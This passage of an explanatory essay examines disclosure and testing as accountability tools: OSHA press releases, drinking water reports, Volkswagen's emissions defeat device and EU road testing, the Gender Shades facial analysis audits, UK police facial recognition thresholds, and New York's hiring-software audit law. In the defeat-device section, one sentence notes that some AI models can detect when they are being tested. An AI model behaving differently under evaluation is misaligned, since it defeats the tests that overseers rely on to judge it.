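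The records were already public, so new information can't explain the result. Nor can a change that affected all mines equally, though one that affected SEC-registered companies more than other owners could. The design also can't show whether the cause was pressure from investors or, more simply, senior managers paying more attention to safety once they had to put the figures in a report under the company's name.

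### Water quality reports in the post

Most households can't switch water suppliers, so a supplier with a bad record has little reason to fear losing customers. In 1996 Congress nevertheless required community water suppliers to give their customers an annual report listing contaminant levels and any violations of drinking water standards. Larger suppliers had to mail the report.

Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that having to mail reports led the larger suppliers to reduce their total violations by 30% to 44%. Severe health violations fell by 40% to 57%, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

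Comparing suppliers that had to mail the report with those that did not helps rule out causes that affected the whole state, such as a drought or a tougher state regulator, but not causes that affected large suppliers more. For example, large suppliers may have had more money and staff to meet federal standards that were changing in the same period. Suppliers also generally take their own water samples, so some of the fall in violations could reflect changes in sampling rather than cleaner water.

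Looking beyond Massachusetts, Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, found reductions in violations nationally too. They also looked for evidence that suppliers were gaming disclosure by fixing the violations customers were likely to notice and letting others get worse, and found none.

It is less clear who put pressure on the suppliers, and two findings cast doubt on the idea that it was angry customers. The Transparency Policy Project says the reports improved little over the years in scope, quality or use. Baker and colleagues found no evidence that suppliers responded differently depending on their customers' demographic or political characteristics. If complaints drove the improvement, we would expect more of it where residents were better placed to complain. The telltale heart effect fits these findings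 better. A manager who has to send every household a letter admitting a violation may want to avoid writing it, even if most households throw it away.

### What happened to the press releases

Congress wrote the mine and water rules into law, but OSHA's press releases depend on whoever runs the agency. OSHA kept issuing them when the presidency passed from a Republican to a Democrat in 2009, according to ISHN's *Cone of silence on enforcement news from US Labor Department*. It stopped when Donald Trump took office in January 2017. Its first releases under Trump promoted safety workshops and partnerships with industry, according to ENR's *OSHA's First Trump-Era Press Releases Omit Sting For Employers*.

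The Labor Department, which oversees OSHA, later decided not to publicise initial accusations. According to JD Supra, this was partly for fairness, since a release could stay online after the employer had got the citation overturned. The concern is reasonable, because OSHA publicised citations before employers could contest them. JD Supra adds that the publicity often made employers less willing to settle.

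OSHA resumed the practice under Joe Biden in 2021, then stopped again when Trump returned to office. Its list of news releases contains none naming a safety violator in February or March 2025. Such releases resumed in April, but at a much lower rate than in the Obama years. The figures for 2009 to 2017 below come from *Press Releases Reduce Workplace Injuries. So Why Has OSHA Stopped Issuing Them?* (Barab, 2017). Barab was OSHA's deputy head under Obama and has an interest in defending the policy.

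| Period | Enforcement releases | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2009 | | 13 |
| January to June 2016 | | 44 |
| Late January to early August 2017 | 9 | 1 to 2 |
| April to December 2025 | 24 | about 3 |
| January to early December 2026 | 36 | about 3 |

The counts for 2025 and 2026 exclude cases in which a company punished a whistleblower, but including them would still give fewer than four a month. A decline in inspections explains little of the difference. Federal inspections fell by 20% in 2025, according to a letter from Democratic senators reported by Occupational Health & Safety (2026), but releases are running more than 90% below their 2016 rate.

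Johnson's study covers the policy's introduction, not its removal, so it can't show how many injuries the cutback has caused. In 2017, Johnson extrapolated that injuries might rise if the policy ended. Restoring the policy might achieve less than it did in 2009, because unions and local newspapers have both weakened, as the American Economic Association notes.

OSHA may now be applying a much higher cut-off. The smallest penalty for safety violations stated in any 2026 headline in OSHA's *News Releases* is $174,000. This is weak evidence because headlines tend to feature the largest fines, but an employer expecting a $50,000 fine now has much less reason to worry about being named in the local paper.

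## Laboratory and road tests of car emissions

Some carmakers reinforced only the side of the car that IIHS crash-tested. They have an even stronger reason to design for emissions tests, because they can't legally sell a model that fails.

The tests mainly measure nitrogen oxides (NOx) and carbon dioxide. Nitrogen oxides damage the lungs and help form smog, and each car must stay under a legal limit for them. Carbon dioxide warms the climate, and in the European Union each maker must meet a target for the average emissions of the new cars it sells. Buyers see the carbon dioxide result as a fuel consumption figure, since a car's carbon dioxide emissions are proportional to the fuel it burns.

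### A test that makers know in advance

To certify a model, a laboratory puts a car on rollers and a driver takes it through a fixed sequence of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust. Regulators publish this sequence, called the drive cycle. Using the same cycle for every car makes the results repeatable and lets regulators compare cars. Because the cycle is published, engineers also know which combinations of speed and acceleration the test will include.

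Suppose the limit is 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, and a car emits 60 in the conditions that the laboratory test covers and 400 in all others. The car passes the test, but if half of ordinary driving falls outside those conditions, it averages 230 on the road, nearly three times the limit. Reducing emissions in that half would cost the maker money without improving the test result.

Europe's old test cycle, which regulators began to replace in 2017, was especially easy to tune cars for. It required only gentle acceleration, and the rules let carmakers choose favourable test conditions, such as a fully charged battery.

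### Fuel use on paper and on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, has tracked the difference between official and real emissions for cars first registered since 2001. Its long series uses fuel and mileage records that German drivers log on a website. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) report in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* that real emissions were 4% above the official figure for cars registered in 2001 and about 37% above it for those registered in 2016.

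If a car's official emissions fell 30% over that period, from 100 to 70, its real emissions would have fallen only about 8%, from 104 to about 96.

Some gap between laboratory and road results is normal. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, a 2017 review, confirmed that driving style, traffic and a car's equipment all have a large influence on fuel use. But these factors would have had to change enormously in 15 years to explain the growth in the gap. An ICCT researcher quoted by CleanTechnica (2017) said the gap also grew much less in the United States, where regulators had long tested cars already on the road. The two markets differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that European carmakers were getting better at producing low results in the test.

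The new European test cycle cut the gap to about 8% for cars registered in 2018, but the gap then began to grow again. Since 2021, new cars in the EU have had to carry meters that record their fuel use and distance travelled. The meters show a gap of 18% for cars without a plug registered in 2021, and 19% for those registered in 2023. ACEA, the European carmakers' association, had objected to ICCT's earlier estimates from drivers' logs and told Euractiv that the meters were the only official source (*Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*). The meters show a larger gap than the logs, probably because the logs include few company cars.

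Plug-in hybrids' real emissions were about five times the official figure in 2023, mainly because the official calculation assumes drivers use the battery far more than they do. If a hybrid emits 150 grams per kilometre on its engine and the rules assume it covers 80% of its distance on electricity, its official figure is 30 grams per kilometre. If the true share is 20%, it emits 120. Carmakers could benefit from this assumption without manipulating anything, because selling more plug-in hybrids lowers their official average.

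The table shows what this did to Europe's progress between 2018 and 2023, by Díaz and colleagues' estimates.

| New cars | Change in official emissions | Estimated change on the road |
|---|---|---|
| All | −28% | −15% |
| All except zero-emission cars | −16% | −1% |

Nearly all the real improvement came from people buying electric cars. Cars with combustion engines improved by 16% in official tests but hardly at all on the road. The meter data cover about 7.8 million cars, and for 2021 and 2022 they closely match the EU's new cars. They are less reliable for 2023, when they cover only about 13% of registrations and may include too many expensive models.

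### Who gains from the gap

Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, argue that car buyers often benefit when makers game fuel tests to get flattering figures. Gaming misleads buyers about running costs, so some of them choose the wrong car. But it also saves makers the cost of better technology, and competition leads them to pass much of that saving on in lower prices. In the paper's simulations of the European market, the lower prices outweighed the harm from bad information over a wide range of assumptions, even for buyers who believed the official figures.

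Suppose a real improvement would add €600 to a car's price and save its owner €400 in fuel. A maker that games the test instead leaves the buyer €200 better off, minus whatever the buyer loses by choosing the wrong model. If the improvement would save more in fuel than it added to the price, gaming the test leaves the buyer worse off. In either case, the extra carbon dioxide harms people who had no part in the sale.

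Customers may have little reason to complain about gaming even after they find out, which is a problem for any disclosure that relies on them to punish it. ICCT (2019) recommended that European fuel labels show average on-road consumption. That would help buyers choose, but it would not by itself change the emissions targets, which depend on the laboratory figures.

### Three diesel cars in California

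The most famous case of gaming an emissions test involved nitrogen oxides (NOx). The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) asked West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on American roads. The award was about $69,000, according to the researchers' conference slides (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted each car with portable instruments and drove it over five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and hills. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator, ran two of the cars through the standard cycle in its own laboratory.

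| Car | NOx on the road, as a multiple of the US limit | NOx on the standard laboratory cycle |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 | Below the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 | Below the limit |
| C | At or below 1, but about 10 on the hilly route | Not tested |

The road tests started with warm engines, so the extra pollution from cold starts can't explain the excess. None of the cars showed a fault code. Car C met the limit on most routes, which suggested that a diesel could be reasonably clean outside the laboratory. The researchers identified the cars only by letter and warned against generalising from three vehicles. The university later confirmed in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) that the two dirtiest cars were Volkswagens.

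### What the software did

A defeat device is, broadly, a part or software that makes a car's emissions controls work less well in normal driving than in the official test. Volkswagen's software compared how the car was being driven with the published test cycles. If they matched, it ran the emissions controls fully. Otherwise it cut them back, and NOx emissions sometimes reached 35 times the limit. Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested.

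The fullest account of Volkswagen's cheating is the statement of facts in its 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, which the company accepted as true. In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers were designing a diesel for the American market, where a stricter NOx limit was about to take effect. Their supervisors realised that they could not design one that would both meet the limit and sell well. Some engineers objected to using software to cheat the emissions tests. At a meeting that November, a senior supervisor decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

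Audi, which Volkswagen owned, had a similar problem with its larger 3.0-litre engine. Those cars cleaned their exhaust by injecting a urea solution. Using enough of it on the road would have required either more frequent refills or a bigger tank, which would have left less boot space. The engineers therefore programmed the cars to inject less outside emissions tests.

In 2012, parts of the exhaust system began to fail in some customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the software was leaving the cars in test mode for too long, which put extra strain on the parts. They made the software better at recognising a test by adding a check of the steering angle, since nobody turns the steering wheel during a test on rollers.

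### Sixteen months of explanations

Some Volkswagen employees learned of the road results in March 2014, and the university's report is dated May 15, 2014. The company admitted the defeat device to regulators on September 3, 2015, almost 16 months after the report's date.

Volkswagen appeared to cooperate during this time. Its engineers formed a task force, which briefed a supervisor in April 2014 on the fines the company could face for each car. Supervisors then decided to conceal the software. At a meeting in October, employees told CARB that driving patterns and technical issues explained the high readings. The company also offered a series of supposed fixes. One was a software update that it presented as an improvement, but the update included the steering-wheel check, which made the defeat device more precise.

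CARB and EPA kept asking more detailed questions and ran more tests of their own. American law requires a new certificate for each model year, and the regulators, unlike the researchers, could withhold it. They threatened to do so for Volkswagen's 2016 cars.

In August 2015, supervisors approved a script for continuing the concealment at a meeting with CARB, to get the 2016 models approved. At the meeting on August 19, one employee disobeyed instructions and told CARB that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the rollers and on the road. The company formally admitted it two weeks later, and EPA made the violation public on September 18.

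The published road tests led to the admission indirectly, mainly by showing regulators what to investigate. The report used labels like "Vehicle A" instead of company names, so buyers could hardly respond to it. Regulators had been certifying these cars since the 2009 model year based on laboratory results, and CARB's own laboratory had just found two of them clean. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the university's researchers, credits CARB with having "carried the torch".

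The threat to refuse approval was probably decisive, since the script was meant to secure approval. But the employee who defied the company also mattered, and nobody knows how long the company would otherwise have kept resisting.

CARB's power to refuse approval also failed once in the same investigation. In January 2015 CARB said it would not approve the 2016 3.0-litre models until Audi confirmed that the cars did not have the same problem. On March 24 Audi employees falsely told CARB that they didn't, and CARB approved the cars the next day. After the September admission, CARB said it would test for defeat devices directly, and it found evidence of one in the 3.0-litre cars too (CARB, 2015). Volkswagen denied this on November 2, but Audi admitted it on November 19.

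### The bill

The two regulators' first announcement, CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, and the total eventually reached about 590,000. Volkswagen had to propose a recall, and CARB rejected its first plan in January 2016. That June, the company agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle claims over the 2.0-litre cars (EPA, *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations*). In January 2017, it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties (US Department of Justice, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*).

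Volkswagen admitted installing the software in 11 million cars worldwide. By July 2026 it had paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, mostly in the United States, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*. Even if only half of that was paid in the United States, it was about €27,000 for each car with the software sold there.

In the earlier model of a company choosing between a real fix and a cosmetic one, a penalty of this size should deter almost any company. Suppose an honest design would have cost €1 billion more than the software. With a €32 billion penalty, the honest design would have been cheaper if the chance of getting caught was above about 3%. If the supervisors made any such calculation in 2006, they must have thought that detection was less likely than that or that the penalty would be much smaller.

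### What counts as a defeat device

Courts are still deciding how much of the gap between test and road emissions is illegal. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison. That August the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a regulator's approval of a car doesn't free its maker from liability for an unlawful device. It also let national courts cap a buyer's compensation at 15% of the price, if that amount is adequate.

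In July 2026 the High Court in London ruled on claims involving five other manufacturers. About 1.6 million people have joined the wider litigation, the largest group action in English legal history. The judge, Sara Cockerill, held that a defeat device must detect the official test and have the purpose of making the emissions controls work better during it, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Judgment handed down in the Pan-NOx Emissions litigation* (2026). The claimants had alleged about 40 types of device in 20 sample vehicles. The judge dismissed every allegation against Ford, Nissan and Renault, as barristers at One Essex Court note.

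Leigh Day (2026), a law firm for the claimants, says the judge found devices that recognised the test in some Peugeot, Citroën and Mercedes cars. She was not persuaded that the Mercedes device affected NOx emissions in practice. Mercedes removed a disputed device in a December 2015 update, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026). This was three months after Volkswagen's admission, so fear of new checks may have played a part, but the timing alone can't establish that.

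The definition matters because a car can pollute heavily on the road without detecting that it is being tested. Laboratories ran the standard European test in a warm room, so a car that cut back its exhaust cleaning whenever the air was below 15°C would pass and then pollute for much of a northern winter. EU courts have treated such designs as potentially unlawful, even if the car does not detect the test. Makers reply that emissions controls sometimes have to work differently to protect the engine. Under the London ruling, a design that merely takes advantage of the test conditions would generally be legal, so its maker would face no penalty in the model.

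In October, the High Court refused the claimants permission to appeal (Claims Journal, *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026). Their lawyers plan to ask the Court of Appeal directly for permission (Leigh Day, *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment*, 2026). Mercedes has since argued that its customers lost nothing and it owes them nothing (Law360, *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*).

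### Testing on the road

American regulators changed their methods within a week of the scandal. On September 25, 2015, EPA announced that it would screen for defeat devices from then on (EPA, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*). CARB extended its enhanced tests to light-duty diesel vehicles from every manufacturer. The West Virginia laboratory later tested five Fiat Chrysler diesels on rollers and on the road (Besch, Chalagalla and Carder, *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*). Fiat Chrysler's American arm pleaded guilty in 2022 to conspiracy over its diesel emissions.

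The EU made road tests part of its approval process. New models had to pass one from September 2017, and all new cars from September 2019. During the test, the car carries portable instruments through ordinary traffic, so its maker can't know the exact sequence of speeds in advance. The law first let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx on the road, and later reduced this to about 1.4 times.

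Volkswagen's admission was only part of the reason for this law. In October 2014, 11 months before the scandal became public, ICCT (2014) published road tests of 15 modern diesels, whose NOx emissions averaged about seven times the European limit. Most of the European data came from members of a European Commission working group that was already drafting rules for road testing. The scandal probably made the rules harder to oppose.

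Roadside sensors in European cities have since recorded much lower NOx from diesel cars that had to pass the road test than from slightly older ones. Both groups faced the same laboratory limit, so a tighter limit can't explain the improvement. Better exhaust technology was also spreading, but carmakers had much less reason to use it fully before the road test.

Diesel's share of new car sales in the EU fell from about half in 2015 to about 12% in 2024, according to ACEA's figures. City driving restrictions, tax changes and the growth of hybrid and electric cars all contributed, so it is unclear how much of the decline the scandal caused. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, in *Firms and Collective Reputation* (2023), found that the scandal also reduced American sales of other German makes, including BMW and Mercedes-Benz. This pressure is crude because it depends on a carmaker's nationality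 rather than its cars' emissions.

By contrast, no law limits how far the same cars' carbon dioxide emissions on the road may exceed their official figures, and that gap has kept growing. The European Commission notes that national authorities now have to check the official figures on cars already in use, but they do so with the laboratory procedure.

The on-board meters could support a stronger rule. From November 29, 2026, new models must send their fuel data to the manufacturer wirelessly, and makers pass such data on to the Commission. EU law requires the Commission to assess, by the end of 2026, a mechanism that would start in 2030 and adjust each maker's results if the gap between laboratory and road emissions grows. Díaz and colleagues want it to start in 2027. A maker whose cars did well only in the laboratory would then have to meet a tougher target.

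## Audits of facial analysis software by skin type and sex

In February 2018, two researchers published error rates for facial analysis software from three companies. They named the companies, whereas the researchers whose road tests led to Volkswagen's admission had identified its cars only by letter. All three companies had released new versions of their software by the end of June.

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) audited software that labels the face in a photograph as male or female. An audit is a structured test of a system against stated criteria by someone other than the team that built it. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++, each sold a version of the software as an online service that other developers could build into their own products.

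### 1,270 members of parliament

The standard photo collections for testing facial analysis software consisted mostly of people with light skin. In one, darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the faces, so a program could get nearly all of them wrong and still score about 95%. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries where women held a large share of the seats. A dermatologist placed each face on a six-point scale of skin type, and the researchers called the first three points lighter and the last three darker. They judged sex from names, titles and appearance.

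This gave four groups: about 271 darker-skinned women, 318 darker-skinned men, 296 lighter-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men. The table shows the percentage of each group whose sex the software got wrong in spring 2017.

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
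| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

A customer who saw only the last column would not have known that IBM's software misclassified about one in three darker-skinned women. Reporting results by skin type alone or sex alone would also have hidden much of the problem, because Face++ did very well on darker-skinned men.

Picture quality can't explain most of the gap. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa separately, where the portraits were consistent in lighting and pose and the parliament had members of both skin types. Microsoft's software made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. Skin colour may not be the direct cause, because hairstyles and face shapes that were rare in the companies' training photos could have had the same effect.

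### Notice before publication

On December 19, 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru sent the paper to the three companies with the company names removed. Fifty-two days later, The New York Times reported the results with the names included. Security researchers follow a similar procedure when they find a flaw in software. They tell the maker privately, give it a fixed time to respond, and then publish the flaw even if it hasn't been fixed. Buolamwini presented IBM's updated results alongside the original ones at the paper's conference launch, so IBM got some credit for responding quickly.

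Naming several companies at once gave each a reason to worry that a rival would fix the problem first. It also made a better news story than anonymous results would have.

### The second audit

In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same faces for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested two companies that the first audit had left out, Amazon and the small face recognition firm Kairos. The table shows the error rates for darker-skinned women.

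| | Spring 2017 (%) | August 2018 (%) | Fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 19.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 30.4 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 17.7 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 | Unknown |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 | Unknown |

The number of darker-skinned women misclassified by Microsoft's software fell from about 56 to about four. Overall error also fell at all three companies, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so they had not improved results for one group at the expense of the others. IBM released its new version 66 days after the private notice, and Microsoft and Face++ released theirs after 189 and 190 days. Amazon's and Kairos's software made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

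Comparing Amazon and Kairos with the other three companies can't show that being named caused those three to improve. A difference-in-differences estimate needs a figure for each group before and after the audit, and nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was 50% then, Amazon improved by about 19 points without being in the audit, almost exactly as much as Microsoft did, whereas a rate of 31% would mean it didn't improve at all. Raji and Buolamwini accept that they can't say how fast the two companies were improving.

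From the companies outside the first audit, Raji and Buolamwini picked Kairos because it had engaged publicly with the audit, and Amazon because it was promoting its software to the police. Both had therefore felt some of the pressure that the audited companies faced. This should make the comparison understate the effect of publicity, but with only two firms, differences in size, budget and customers could easily outweigh that bias.

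The comparison does rule out one alternative explanation, that the technology had improved so much by August 2018 that any large company's software would do well. Amazon had as much money and talent as Microsoft, but its software's error rate for darker-skinned women was about 20 times as high.

IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, which is better evidence of cause than the timing. The two tests were about 15 months apart, and the companies didn't know about the audit for roughly the first seven, so some of the improvement may have come before they were notified. IBM's 66 days is also a short time to collect new photographs, retrain a model and release it, which suggests that some of the work was already under way. Publication very probably caused a substantial part of the improvement, but the data can't show how much.

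### A threshold that removes the hard cases

IBM tested the new version of its software on its own set of photos, modelled on the parliamentary ones, and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM counted only faces that the software classified with at least 99% confidence, while Raji and Buolamwini counted every face that it classified.

For example, suppose the software reports high confidence for 60 out of 100 women and gets two of them wrong, and gets 15 of the other 40 wrong. Its error rate is 17% for all the women but only 3.3% for the 60. Both figures are accurate, and the lower one is relevant to a customer who discards the uncertain answers.

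Amazon made a similar argument in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, in which Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at its cloud division, called the second audit misleading. Wood objected that:

- The audit tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as sex, and not facial recognition, which matches a face to a particular person. The police use the second.
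- The auditors had not said what confidence threshold they used. Amazon told police to use 99%.
- Amazon had improved the software in November 2018, after the test. Its own test of more than 12,000 images, covering six ethnicities, found no significant difference in accuracy.

Facial analysis does differ from facial recognition, and *Note to Press* (2019), from the American technology think tank ITIF, complained that nearly all the coverage had confused the two. Amazon's own test is harder to assess because Wood gave no error rates. The test also grouped people by ethnicity, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru had used skin type because skin varies so much within an ethnic group.

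The argument about thresholds depends on what customers do. An American sheriff's office that used Amazon's software said it neither set nor used a confidence threshold (Biometric Update, *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*). One office doesn't show what most police did, but it shows that a recommendation in the documentation was not a reliable safeguard. Twenty-six researchers, including Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division, then published a rebuttal of Amazon's response and asked the company to stop selling the software to police (Biometric Update, *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*).

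### Tests of recognition itself

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, answered part of Amazon's first objection in 2019. It tested 189 facial recognition algorithms, a majority of the industry's. When the algorithms checked whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. African American women often had the highest rates. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, *Gender Shades* prompted NIST to examine these differences.

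The problem that Buolamwini and Gebru found in gender classification also existed in face recognition, where errors are more dangerous. Fixing it in the first task did not fix it in the second, much as reinforcing the driver's side of a car did little to protect the passenger. A company could have cut its error rate on the parliamentary photos to nearly zero without changing the software that police used to look for suspects.

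It is also unclear how far the improvement extends to other photos of the same kind. The auditors had not shared their set with anyone before the second test, so companies could not train on it directly. But they had named the six parliaments the portraits came from, and IBM had built an imitation of the set. An independent test on new faces would have shown how far the improvement extended.

### The withdrawals of 2020

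In June 2020, during mass protests for racial equality in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not let police use its product until Congress passed a law on the technology.

The protests were the obvious trigger for the withdrawals, which came more than two years after the first audit. Workers, shareholders and civil rights groups had also been pressing Amazon since 2018, partly over surveillance, a concern unrelated to error rates. The audit gave these campaigners evidence, which shareholders cited in a letter to Amazon. Kamala Harris, then a senator, also cited the audit in letters to the FBI and other federal agencies. The audit may have made the withdrawals more likely, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the protests and other pressure. IBM and Microsoft had by then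 greatly reduced the errors that the audit measured, but this did not protect them from the wider dispute.

San Francisco banned city agencies from using face recognition in May 2019, and Oakland and Somerville passed bans too. Federal regulators later barred a retailer from using the technology in its stores for five years, noting more false matches in stores that served mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods, according to FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

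### Should anyone want it to be accurate?

Some of the strongest criticism of accuracy audits came from people who had done them. Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, told Congress that software that classifies skin type fairly well can help police single people out by skin type. She cited an Intercept investigation that reported IBM had used New York police footage to develop a tool for searching video by skin tone. She asked for a moratorium on police adoption of face recognition until there were rules for it.

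Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) warned that audits like theirs could harm the people they were meant to protect. A company can cause harm while fixing the problems an audit finds. To make its software work on more kinds of faces, IBM compiled a large collection of pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, showing people who had never agreed to help train face recognition. A narrow audit can also encourage companies to fix only the groups and tasks it covers. In *Written testimony* to a congressional committee, another witness feared that weak standards would let vendors call their products safe and fair without regard to how customers used them.

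Campaigners who rely on error rates may lose their argument when those rates fall. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* describes this happening in London, where better accuracy is making objections based on bias less convincing. Objections about privacy and freedom don't depend on accuracy, and a perfectly accurate system might do more harm to both.

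### British police and the 0.8 setting

British police forces run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). They use software from Cognitec, which neither audit had tested. The Home Office commissioned an evaluation from the National Physical Laboratory, a British measurement institute, which reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

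The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) and searched for them among about 180,000 custody images. With no similarity threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. In another 3,914 searches, the volunteer had no photo in the database, so any match was false. The table shows how often the software returned a false match in these searches at a threshold of 0.8.

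| Person in the search photo | Searches with a false match (%) |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04 |
| Asian | 4.0 |
| Black | 5.5 |
| Black men | 0.4 |
| Black women | 9.9 |
| Aged 21 to 29 | 5.2 |
| Aged 42 to 76 | 0.1 |

The rate for Black people is more than 100 times the rate for white people. The gap is certainly large, but the ratio is imprecise, because the 0.04% rate for white people would mean fewer than two searches even if it applied to all 3,914. The police database is also about 100 times as big as the one in the test, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. That person is the one at risk, and may have no connection with the crime.

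At a threshold of 0.9, the false matches disappeared. The software still found 91.9% of the people who were in the database, including 98% of the Asian people but only 87% of the Black people.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the decision the following month because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

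The lost matches surely included both correct and false ones, but the published figures don't give the proportions. In the laboratory, a threshold of 0.9 removed only about 8% of the correct matches, which would suggest that most of the lost matches were false. However, the laboratory used clear photographs, and a blurred image from a security camera may score badly even when the match is correct. The Home Office and the police chiefs would not say which threshold forces were using.

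The software's users had reason to prefer the less accurate setting, because it gave them more leads while other people bore most of the risk. Car buyers are in a similar position when makers game fuel tests. Cognitec had released this version in 2020 and had improved the product several times since, according to Biometric Update, but the police had not installed the improvements, so the maker was not the main obstacle. Microsoft could update an online service for all its customers at once, whereas a fix for software that customers run themselves helps nobody until they install it.

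### After publication

The Home Office published the laboratory's findings on December 4, 2025. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had learned of the bias only the week before. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it disappointing that nobody had told it earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The police reissued their guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The Home Office had already bought a replacement algorithm, so publication can't have caused the purchase, though the test results may have.

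The regulator also audited five police forces and made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part (Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*). Essex Police had paused its live cameras, which scan faces in the street, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

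The Home Office's main reassurance had been that trained people check every match. In November 2026 the inspectorate reported that some investigators didn't know a match was a lead, not evidence, and that some hadn't made enough further enquiries before acting on a match. It also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities (Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026)). Police documents recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, but nobody knows how many people officers had questioned because of a false match.

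That same month the government promised a law requiring independent tests for bias and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a police force from using the technology. The Home Office had expected the replacement algorithm to be in operation in 2026, but it will reach forces from 2027, according to *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (Home Office, 2026).

The Home Office now describes the new algorithm as free of bias. Its 2025 summary made a narrower claim, that forces can use the algorithm at settings with no significant difference between groups. The old software also had a setting at which it made no false matches in the laboratory. Whether the new algorithm leads to more equal treatment will depend on which threshold forces choose and whether they keep to it when it gives them fewer leads.

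## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Buolamwini and Gebru chose which companies to audit and published the results themselves, whereas New York City has tried to make companies arrange and publish audits of the hiring software they use. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing on July 5, 2023, an employer may use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

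Local Law 144 doesn't limit how biased a tool may be. An employer can post an audit result showing severe bias and keep using the software, although other discrimination laws still apply. Breaking the law carries a fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The auditor must not have helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the employer or vendor still hires the auditor, so the audit is not independent in the way that IIHS crash tests are, since IIHS buys the cars from dealers itself.

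### The impact ratio

The main result of each audit is a set of impact ratios:

Impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

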